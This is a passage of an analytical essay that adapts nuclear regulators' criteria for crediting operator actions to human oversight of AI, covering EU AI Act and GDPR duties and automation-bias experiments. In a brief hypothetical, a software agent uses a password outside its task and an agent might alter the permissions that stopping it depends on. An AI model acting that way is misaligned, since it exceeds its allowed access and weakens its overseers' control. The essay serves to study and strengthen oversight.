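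The regulator eventually abandoned the rule because it would not have greatly reduced the number of exemption requests, as intended. Physical protection therefore remained the requirement in these shared areas, and a plant that wants to use operators instead has to ask for an exemption. (The fire rules do allow manual actions in some other situations, for example with dedicated shutdown equipment.) The criteria survive in NUREG-1852, which NRC staff use as a reference guide when they review such requests. It isn't a regulation, and an action can meet every criterion in it and still fall short of the fire rules, because the reviewer also has to consider whether enough other protection remains, such as detection and suppression.

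### Feasible and reliable

NRC staff consider an action feasible if people can complete it within the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, with a high success rate, under the varying conditions a real fire might produce. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

Many claims about human oversight of AI establish only that intervention is feasible. A demonstration in which a reviewer spots a bad output and presses the stop button shows that the button works and that a person can use it, but gives very little evidence about whether reviewers would catch and stop bad outputs during routine operation.

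The table lists the NRC's criteria, with a possible equivalent for the pharmacist in the last column.

| Criterion | What a nuclear plant must show | Equivalent for the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Crews can diagnose, travel, act and confirm the result, with time to spare | She has enough time per order at the busiest hour |
| Environment | People can reach the place, work there and leave despite smoke, heat, noise, radiation or darkness | She can concentrate despite interruptions |
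| Equipment | The fire will not disable what the operator has to use, and the operator can get to it | Her rejection works even when the AI system is failing |
| Indications | Instruments show that action is needed, which action, and whether it worked | She sees the original record, and a confirmation that the order stopped |
| Communications | Contact between the control room and the plant survives the fire | She can reach the prescriber |
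| Portable and protective equipment | Keys, ladders and breathing apparatus work and are in a known place | She can open reference sources and a backup copy of the record |
| Staffing | Every shift has enough qualified people without conflicting duties | Nobody expects her to serve the counter at the same time |
| Procedures | Written instructions cover every action | She has written grounds for refusing an order |
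| Training | Everyone who may have to act has practised | Regular and agency pharmacists have practised on this system |
| Demonstration | An established crew, picked at random, completes the action in time | Pharmacists stop wrong orders in the software they actually use |

Some of these criteria are harder to meet than they look. A fire can cause an electrical fault that drives a motorised valve so hard that nobody can turn it by hand afterwards. The fire that made the manual action necessary has then also made it impossible. A software agent presents a similar problem if the command to stop it runs on the server it has just overloaded, or depends on permissions it can change.

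An indication can also be inadequate because it shows that something is wrong but not what caused it. NRC staff give the example of a coolant level that falls because a valve has closed by mistake. The operator can see the drop on the level gauge but needs other instruments to find out which valve closed. A pharmacist who sees only a red "high risk" label on an order has the same problem, and has to search the record for the reason while other orders wait.

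When counting the staff available for a manual action, the NRC excludes people who already have another job in the emergency. During a fire, neither members of the fire brigade nor control-room operators may also perform the manual action. Every shift must have enough people, because a fire can start at any time and night shifts usually have the fewest staff. A hospital could not meet this standard by naming a pharmacist who is in the building but busy with other work.

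### The time margin

To show that an action is feasible, the plant compares the time available with the time a crew needed in a demonstration, allowing for uncertainty about how fast the fire might develop. To show that the action is reliable, the plant must also allow for uncertainty about how the crew will perform. NRC staff mention possible delays from locked doors, stiff handwheels, faulty radios, smoke, water on the floor, differences in physical strength, and the discomfort some people feel in breathing apparatus. A demonstration can't reproduce all of these, so the plant must show that the crew would have extra time.

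A panel of experts met twice in 2004, while the NRC still hoped to issue its rule, to estimate how much extra time would be enough. Their work suggested a factor of two, so an action that takes 12 minutes in a demonstration would need 24 minutes available. NUREG-1852 presents the exercise as an illustration and does not require plants to use the factor. The chemical consultants prefer to use no more than half of the time before a process becomes unsafe, which is nearly the same margin. The agreement is reassuring, but both figures come from professional judgment, so they don't confirm each other as two measurements would.

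The amount of analysis depends on how much time operators have and how complex the action is. If they have several hours for a simple action, NRC staff expect a short justification. If they have tens of minutes at most and the action is complex, the plant has to examine every criterion closely, and even then a simple pass-or-fail assessment may not be possible. This rule seems sensible for AI deployers too, who could otherwise write as much documentation for a reviewer with a whole day per case as for one with a minute.

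Extra time helps a slow crew, but not a person who has reached the wrong conclusion and sees no reason to reconsider. This limitation matters less for fires than for AI review. The NRC distinguishes preventive actions, which operators take as soon as they know there is a fire, from reactive ones, which respond to an unwanted change in the plant. Preventive actions need no further diagnosis, and a procedure guides operators through reactive ones. The pharmacist's task is mostly diagnosis. If the AI system's summary hides a penicillin allergy, she could still approve the order even with twice as much time.

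### What a demonstration proves

A plant should not rely on a manual action until a crew has demonstrated it. The crew has to perform the whole sequence, from recognising the need to confirming the effect, with minimum staffing and the procedures operators would use in practice. If the crew takes too long, the plant can change the crew's route, store the tools closer to where they are needed or assign more people, and try again. If the crew is still too slow, the plant has to go back to physical protection.

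NRC staff accept regular training for simple actions but expect periodic demonstrations of complex ones, such as those where people in different places must act in a fixed order or the operator has to interpret many alarms at once. Not every crew has to repeat the full demonstration every year. One crew may perform it in a training cycle, and the time margin is supposed to cover the differences between that crew and the others. Inspectors may also ask to see an action performed.

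The logic holds reasonably well where crews differ mainly in speed. Reviewers of AI output can differ in what they notice, and an extra ten minutes won't make a reviewer who misses drug interactions catch them. A hospital that borrowed the idea of a representative crew would first have to show that its pharmacists miss similar errors at similar rates.

### How soon a design may depend on a person

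Designers of nuclear plants also have to decide how soon they can assume an operator will act. The American Nuclear Society's standard ANS-58.8 sets minimum response times for safety-related actions. As NRC staff point out, these times include a deliberate safety margin, and real operators were expected to act faster. A designer who follows the standard therefore plans for its interval and not for a crew's best time in training. For manual actions in fires, the NRC borrowed the standard's principle of allowing operators more time than they should need, although the standard was not written specifically for such actions.

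Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems not to depend on operator action for about the first 30 minutes after a fault. A plant can rely on earlier action, but has to justify it. The regulator also prefers passive features and automatic systems to administrative controls, such as written instructions.

The 30-minute figure applies to reactors, and nobody should copy it into a safety case for software. But the British approach is still helpful because it reverses the usual order. A deployer would first work out how long the system can stay safe without human intervention, and only then credit a person. An agent that can delete a customer's files in seconds would probably need an automatic limit on deletions, with a person deciding later whether to lift it.

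### Changing the plant and testing the operators

A human action that justified safety credit in one design may not justify it after the design changes. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of the plan its staff use to review licence applications, calls for a new review when a modification changes people's roles, tasks, the order or timing of their actions, or overall workload, and could affect safety. One example is replacing an automatic function with a manual one. Applicants may use methods other than those in the chapter, but they have to identify the differences and explain why their alternative is acceptable.

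The chapter also extends this review to more actions. Earlier guidance concentrated on actions that a risk calculation had marked as important. The NRC found that other actions needed similar review because a design analysis relied on them, so it added operator actions credited in the accident analyses and in the plans for backup systems. The same test is right for AI. If a safety case relies on the pharmacist, her task needs review even if nobody has calculated how important it is.

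I expect this requirement to transfer to AI deployment better than almost any other, but to take more work there. A nuclear plant may keep the same controls for decades, while a hospital's supplier can replace the model behind the software overnight. The new version may propose more orders per hour, write more persuasive summaries or make different mistakes. After any of these changes, the pharmacist is doing a different job from the one she was tested on.

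Nuclear plants can also assume a minimum level of competence, because the regulator licenses each of their operators individually. According to Bridges and colleagues, the rules require every power plant operator to take a yearly test on abnormal procedures, most of which concern people acting as protection layers. The NRC estimates that the mandatory reporting and recordkeeping under its operator-licence rules takes 171,299 hours.

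Nuclear operator licensing is changing. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a February slide deck, describes revisions to the licensing rules and to the grading of operating tests, so that the grading of mistakes more closely reflects their importance for safety. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the regulator proposed a wider overhaul that would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff and reduce routine recordkeeping. The NRC's chairman argues that the changes keep strong safety margins. They are still a proposal, but an AI company that promises "nuclear-grade" oversight should probably specify which year's rules it means.

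### What carries over to AI

These requirements fit AI systems best when the human barrier is a person responding to an alarm. Suppose a company runs a software agent on customers' accounts, and a monitor alerts an on-call engineer whenever the agent uses a password outside its task. The company calculates that the engineer can prevent serious harm by cutting off the agent's access within 30 minutes. In a demonstration during office hours, the engineer takes 11 minutes. Doubling that gives 22 minutes, which is within the limit.

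At three in the morning, the same engineer needs another ten minutes to wake up, find a laptop and log in. The response now takes 21 minutes, which is still feasible, but the factor of two raises the time required to 42 minutes, so it no longer passes. The company could pay someone to stay awake, or let the monitor suspend the agent automatically and have the engineer decide whether to restart it. The figures are invented, but the company would not have found the problem by checking only that it had a procedure and an engineer on call.

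Continuous review of AI output is a much worse fit. A chemical or nuclear operator usually waits for a defined signal and then follows instructions written for it. The pharmacist gets no signal when an order is wrong in a way the software has not detected, and has no instructions for an error that nobody has listed.

Her professional licence shows that she knows about medicines, but not that she can catch this system's mistakes after reading forty correct orders. Many people who review AI output, such as recruiters checking a ranked list of applicants, have no comparable qualification, and their employers may never have defined what counts as an error. Those employers would have to write that definition first, because without it nobody can train the reviewers or tell whether they have succeeded.

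A hospital that met all the adapted criteria could reasonably claim that its pharmacists are ready to review orders, because they have the time, information, authority and training. It could not yet claim a failure probability of 0.1, because none of the criteria measures how many wrong orders the pharmacists stop.

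## What AI law and standards require of human oversight

A legal duty to count the wrong orders that pharmacists stop would most likely come from the EU's AI Act, which regulates human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI in many medical devices. The Act divides the duties between a system's provider, which develops it, and its deployer, which uses it. In the hospital example, the software supplier is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Software that recommends doses usually counts as a medical device, so the medication system would probably be high-risk.

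Some dangerous systems are not high-risk in this sense. For example, a software agent that can delete a company's customer records may fall outside the Act's categories, in which case its deployer has none of the oversight duties described here.

### Who has to do what

Four articles matter most for a human barrier.

| Article | Who must comply | Main requirement | Nearest thing to a measurement |
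|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Find the risks and reduce them, by design where possible | Tests of the AI system against thresholds set in advance |
| 13, instructions for use | Provider | Tell the deployer what the system can do, where it may fail and how people should oversee it | The system's own accuracy figures |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Build the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Confirmation by two people, for remote biometric identification only |
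| 26, deployers' duties | Deployer | Follow the instructions and assign capable overseers | Logs, which the deployer keeps for at least six months |

None of the four mentions a catch rate, a response time for the overseer or a drill. Article 9 comes closest. It requires the provider to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds and then test the system against them. The tests must also ensure that the system meets the other requirements in the same part of the Act, including that people can oversee it effectively. A strict regulator could therefore argue that the supplier has to test the software and the pharmacist together. But the article refers to testing the AI system, so a supplier that measured only how often the software proposes a wrong dose could reasonably claim to have done enough. The hospital would then know how often the initiating event occurs but not how likely the pharmacist,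 its last layer, is to miss it.

Article 13 requires the supplier to describe the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the oversight measures, including any tools that help people interpret the output. This would help the hospital, which needs to know what errors to expect before it can train anyone to catch them. However, in its instructions the supplier could require a qualified pharmacist to review every order but not state how many she can properly review in an hour.

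The European Commission's *Article 14* (official online text as of 27 July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Providers must enable those assigned to oversight to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. A supplier could probably satisfy much of this by demonstrating a pharmacist finding the patient's allergies, rejecting an order and stopping the system. The NRC would call such an intervention feasible, but would want more evidence before calling it reliable.

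A safe state is harder to define for medicines than for a crane. If the pharmacist halts the system mid-shift, patients still need their drugs, so the hospital must have another way to write and check orders.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output or to miss what it fails to flag. This is a modest goal, because a training slide could make pharmacists aware of the bias without the supplier changing the screen layout or the hospital changing the workload, both of which encourage it.

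The article is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a person from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The word "separately" should discourage the second person from looking at the first person's answer. But both people may be comparing the same two blurred photographs, and the article does not require anyone to measure how often they make the same mistake.

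The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital, as deployer, to use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article's next paragraph, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked about the oversight duty tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who is responsible, but it gives little evidence of competence and none of the catch rate.

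Dividing the duties this way can leave human oversight untested under actual working conditions. Suppose the supplier tests its software with pharmacists who have three minutes per order, but the hospital gives its own pharmacists one. If the instructions set no minimum review time, both organisations may have complied with the Act. The supplier knows what errors its software makes and the hospital knows how busy its staff are, but neither has to measure how well the hospital's pharmacists catch those errors in the time they have.

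### When the duties begin

These duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It sets 2 December 2027 as the application date for stand-alone high-risk systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of EU product-safety law, including medical devices. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for deployers.

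If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to its type, it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private hospital that installs the medication software in 2027 might therefore never come under these articles. If the supplier later replaces the underlying model, the hospital's lawyers will have to decide whether that is a significant change in design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

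The amendment also weakened a training duty that applies to AI systems generally. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they have to take measures to support its development. Legislators said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. Because of this change, a deployer can't cite compliance with the literacy rule as evidence that its reviewers are competent.

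The European Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the oversight articles. The guidelines could explain what evidence would show that people can oversee a system effectively.

### What the standards add

EU product law usually sets general requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. Once the Commission has published a reference to a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This gives the people who write the standards considerable influence over what "effective" oversight will mean in practice.

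The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. Following the draft gives providers no presumption of compliance. The July regulation cites delays in preparing standards as one reason the Act had become harder to comply with than legislators expected. For now, no finished European standard specifies how to measure a catch rate, time an intervention or run a drill.

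ISO/IEC 42105, an international document on human oversight of AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. Its committee is writing it as guidance, so it can recommend that deployers test their overseers but cannot require them to. A contract or a regulator could make such a recommendation binding.

Medical-device makers already have a more demanding risk-management standard, ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019. Under this standard, a manufacturer should first make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on safety information and user training. Article 9 of the AI Act adopts much the same order.

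To guard against a tenfold overdose, a safe design would prevent the software from proposing a dose above a fixed maximum. A protective measure would be an automatic check that blocks the order or sounds an alarm. A line in the manual telling pharmacists to verify every dose would be safety information, which ranks lowest. A supplier's statement that "a human will review the output" is often only safety information too, because the supplier doesn't employ the reviewer or decide how much time she has.

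ISO 14971 also requires the manufacturer to verify that each risk control is in place and effective. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a measured catch rate. A manufacturer that relies on the pharmacist's review to reduce a risk needs some evidence that the review reduces it, and a usability test with pharmacists would be a natural way to get it. However, the standard does not set a failure probability, and a small test cannot support a strong claim. Suppose 15 pharmacists each receive one wrong order and all 15 stop it. This result would occur about one time in five if their true failure probability were 0.1, and about one time in twenty if it were 0.18.

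The manufacturer's test also concerns its own participants and conditions. The hospital would have to show that its night shift performs as well.

### Meaningful human involvement in data-protection law

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has already produced disputes about whether human review is real. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use the personal data. Hennis (2026) points out in a consultancy's blog post, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, that buying the software does not move this duty to the supplier.

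Under guidelines from European data-protection regulators, which Zwenne (2022) quotes in a set of Dutch lecture slides, a decision is not solely automated if a human reviews an automated recommendation and takes other factors into account in the final decision. Merely symbolic human intervention does not count, so a company cannot escape Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve".

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 judgment on Schufa, a German credit-scoring company. According to a document from the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, Article 22 can apply even if a human takes the final decision, when that decision depends mainly on an automatically generated probability score. If the hospital's pharmacist reads only the AI's summary, her review would be a poor legal defence and a poor safety barrier, because she brings no other factors to the decision. Both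 the legal test and the safety analysis support giving her the original record and time to read it.

The clearest examination of an actual review process came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the company argued that members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. The court held that Uber had not shown that this work was much more than a symbolic act. It found no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a blocked driver and then decided whether to make the block permanent. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* likewise records that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports its conclusion that the decisions were solely automated.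 (WageIndicator's summary ends with a paragraph stating the opposite, which conflicts with its own account of the court's reasoning.)

The court required Uber to supply the evidence, and describing a team and a procedure was not enough. A deployer who expects a similar challenge should therefore keep records of what reviewers looked at, whom they contacted and how often they changed the outcome.

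Such records would still not establish a catch rate. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists reject 300 of 20,000 orders in a year. This is good evidence that they have the power to refuse orders and use it. But in the earlier example only four harmful orders reach them each year, and the 300 rejections might include all four or none. Hennis suggests that reviewers should depart from the system's proposal often enough to prove that they can. That is a reasonable check for rubber-stamping, but a low rate of disagreement could result from either an inattentive reviewer or an excellent system.

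In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated on the case, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the finding rested on "the complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and will appeal, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

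Deployers can learn more about human review from the 2023 judgment than from the fine, even though the fine is large. A finding that nobody intervened does not establish how good an intervention must be.

The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) offered draft guidance and drew on Article 14 of the AI Act to clarify the purpose of human involvement. This helps only a little, because Article 14 contains no measure of effectiveness. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the draft called for reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted. The guidance that followed in July 2025 expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper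 on meaningful human intervention*.

PPC Land also describes a European Commission proposal of November 2025 that would change Article 22 itself from an individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could have made it. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment that took effect in July.

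Even in its present form, Article 22 sets a yes-or-no test of whether a decision is solely automated. If a pharmacist reads the full record, uses her own judgment and catches 60 per cent of the wrong orders, the decision is very probably not solely automated, but the hospital would still miss its safety target by a factor of three.

### Doubts about relying on oversight

In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, doubted that human review is the right tool for governing AI and suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. This makes sense for a bank whose models make more decisions than its staff could read. A senior manager who answers for a model has a reason to pay for tests and to withdraw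 the model if it performs badly. But accountability does not stop an individual wrong payment, so a bank that adopted this approach would have to rely on automatic limits or other barriers to reduce that risk.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input. Green found that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore give governments cover to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human appears to be in charge.

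The second problem affects safety credit because it concerns decisions made before anyone reviews a case. A hospital might reject software that proposes 40 harmful orders a year if it had to justify the software alone, but accept it if the supplier says a pharmacist checks every order. If the pharmacist catches few of the errors, relying on that promise leaves patients less safe than refusing the software would have.

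Green proposes that institutions carry the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that empirical evidence supports any human oversight it plans to rely on. The public would then review the justification in a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. For a private hospital, an independent assessor might have to replace the democratic stage. The first stage would transfer easily to a hospital, because it is essentially what Bridges and colleagues expect of a chemical plant before it counts an operator as a safety barrier.

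One difficulty is that nobody can measure how well people oversee a system in use before they use it. The hospital could partly solve this with a trial that runs the software alongside its existing process, with no effect on patients, and records which wrong proposals the pharmacists catch. A second difficulty is that the existing process may be worse and equally unmeasured. Pharmacists already check doctors' orders, and few hospitals could say what share of the doctors' errors they stop. It would be odd to block a much more accurate system because its human check lacked evidence that the old one never had. Green's demand is easier to defend if it applies to the hospital's safety claim rather than to the software. The hospital would then need evidence of how well the pharmacist catches errors if its claim depends on her, or evidence that the software is safe enough without her if it doesn't.

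Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that policymakers confuse control with oversight. Control is operational and aims to prevent failures before or during a system's operation. Oversight is a matter of governance or takes place after the event, and often aims at detection, remedy or better incentives. An overseer who wants to prevent harm still needs some form of control. For example, an engineer alerted by an anomaly detector cannot prevent harm without a way to intervene.

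A pharmacist who refuses an order exercises control, while a committee that studies last month's errors performs oversight. Only the pharmacist's refusal can count as a barrier against that order. The AI Act uses "human oversight" for both, since Article 14 includes monitoring the system as well as the power to stop it. Claiming "human oversight in line with Article 14" in a safety case is therefore not enough to identify a barrier.

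The line between control and oversight is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which a person watches a system in real time and intervenes, which closely resembles control. They acknowledge that an inspector at the end of an automated production line could fit either category, depending on whether the analyst treats the line and the inspector as one system or two. They leave that choice to management but want the organisation to document the goals of supervision and how the arrangement achieves them. This documentation matters more than the choice of category when deciding whether to credit human intervention as a safety barrier.

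They also think some oversight cannot work, however conscientious the person is. Their example is AI-written changes to complex software, which tests can check. They regard real-time human oversight of these changes as meaningless because even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will affect. On this view, giving a reviewer more time or authority would not justify more credit. This view seems too sweeping for small changes with obvious errors, but plausible for the subtle interactions that cause the worst failures.

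Manheim and Homewood say that the AI Act's claim that oversight makes it possible to regulate AI is "asserted without evidence" and without clearly defined requirements. This is slightly unfair to the wording of Article 14, which requires providers to make effective oversight possible and says that oversight "shall aim" to prevent or minimise risks, not that people generally succeed. But they are right about the lack of evidence. The article directs oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which makes sense only if people can reduce those risks, and the Act does not require anyone to show that they can.

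### What defenders of the law can reply

Catching errors is only one purpose of human oversight. GDPR Article 22 gives people affected by many permitted automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. An Uber driver accused of taking a needless detour may know that a road was closed. A reviewer who listens to him could reach a better decision than the software. Even if she didn't, he would have had a hearing and would have someone to hold responsible. Judging this right by catch rate alone would miss much of its purpose. Manheim and Homewood accept that accountability is a separate requirement, which meaningful oversight may support but does not guarantee.

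This reply supports keeping a human involved but doesn't justify giving that human safety credit, because people usually contest a decision after it has been made. Contesting may limit the harm to a driver who gets his account back within a day, and his explanation gives the reviewer information that the software lacked. The right to contest helps a patient much less after a tenfold overdose.

The other main reply is that a general law cannot specify numbers. The AI Act covers credit scoring, examinations, border control and medical devices, and no single catch rate or response time could suit them all, so Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Standards bodies can consult specialists in each field and revise their documents more easily than legislators can revise a law. On this view, Manheim and Homewood are complaining about an ordinary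 division of labour between legislators and standards bodies, although they are right to worry about what happens if the standards are late or vague.

The law could require a measurement without setting a passing score. Article 9 already does this for the AI system by requiring providers to define thresholds in advance and test against them, and Article 13 requires them to report the system's accuracy to deployers. A standard could apply the same approach to people by requiring the supplier to measure what share of known errors representative pharmacists catch at a stated workload, and to publish the result in the instructions for use. The hospital would then have to check whether its own pharmacists match that result. Until a standard requires this, a hospital can make the supplier's figure a condition of purchase.

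## Experiments on people checking automated output

To measure how often people catch wrong output, researchers plant errors or choose cases with a known answer, then count how many errors the reviewers miss. In 2025, Biro and colleagues did this with a task similar to the pharmacist's. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they showed 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors edited the drafts as they saw fit and then "sent" them, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained.

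On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the wrong drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one doctor corrected them all. Ninety per cent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 per cent that they were safe to use. If the hospital's pharmacist missed errors at the same rate, her failure probability would be about 0.67, and roughly 2.7 of the four harmful orders that reach her each year would get through. A single simulation with 20 doctors can't establish her actual failure probability, but it is a good reason not to assume 0.1.

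All these doctors worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show whether the drafts caused the misses. A doctor who wrote the reply from scratch might have made the same mistake. To detect automation bias, researchers need to compare people who see the automated output with people who do the same task without it.

### Automation bias in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a newly developed AI system but actually simulated by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

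Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on correct output would have concluded that experience made little difference. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely to be right as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

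The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so the table does not include their unaided accuracy. The drop from about 80 per cent therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. A wrong rating is not always dangerous, because neighbouring ratings can lead to the same treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, accounts for this by sorting the ratings into benign, intermediate and malignant, and counting an answer as accurate if it falls in the right group. A safety analysis needs a similar grouping.

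In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with AI prompts and, separately, without them. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers looked less often and for less time when the AI had failed to mark a cancer. This suggests that many of the extra misses occurred because the readers searched less, rather than because they saw the cancer and dismissed it.

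The result gives a rare estimate of the dependence between an automated layer and the person checking it. The readers' failure probability on these cases rose from 0.29 unaided to 0.61 with the AI. By the nuclear handbook's formulas, this is a dependence of about 45 per cent, slightly below the "high" level. The estimate is imprecise because the study had only ten readers and a test set with unusually many AI errors. But multiplying the AI's failure probability by the readers' unaided one would have underestimated the number of missed cancers by about half.

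People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This is another reason to hide the first pharmacist's approval from the second.

### Doctors with a language model

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of doctors who could consult ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half the doctors could consult the model's unaltered recommendations,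 and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

Doctors who can choose when to consult a model have more chance to think for themselves than a pharmacist whose screen always shows an order. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of the participants consulted the model. Doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent; the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right 90.5 per cent of the time among doctors with unaltered recommendations and 76.1 per cent among those with flawed ones.

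These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases had no planted error. If that group matched the first group's 90.5 per cent on its three unaltered cases, it must have scored about 62 per cent on the other three to average 76.1 per cent overall. This rough estimate includes doctors who never looked at the wrong recommendation. It is higher than the doctors' score with the draft messages, but well below the 87.5 per cent that the hospital in the example needs.

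### Reviewers who resisted wrong advice

Some reviewers do well even when the automated output is wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. Some of the markings were false and pointed to normal anatomy. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of the scans with false markings unremarkable when they read them without the AI, but only 23 per cent when they saw the markings. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60 to 47 per cent. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent unremarkable both times.

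The AI did not sway the very experienced readers on this measure, although they found something suspicious in more than a third of these normal scans even without it. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. Very experienced radiologists did much worse in the mammography experiment, so a deployer can't claim credit for reviewers just because they are senior.

The difference may depend on how easily a reader can check the AI's output. A false marking on a scan shows the reader where to look. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, says that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify independently. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors with detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can inspect a marked spot quickly, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as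 making one. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images that resembled those from a baggage scanner. The volunteers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they say that something is there. Both habits are reasonable if the aim is to be right as often as possible, because "nothing here" is nearly always the correct answer, but they lead people to miss the rare exceptions that a safety barrier is meant to catch.

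*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern among people who label images for AI systems. As the targets became more common, the labellers missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. In one experiment, they missed more than half the targets when 10 per cent of the images contained one.

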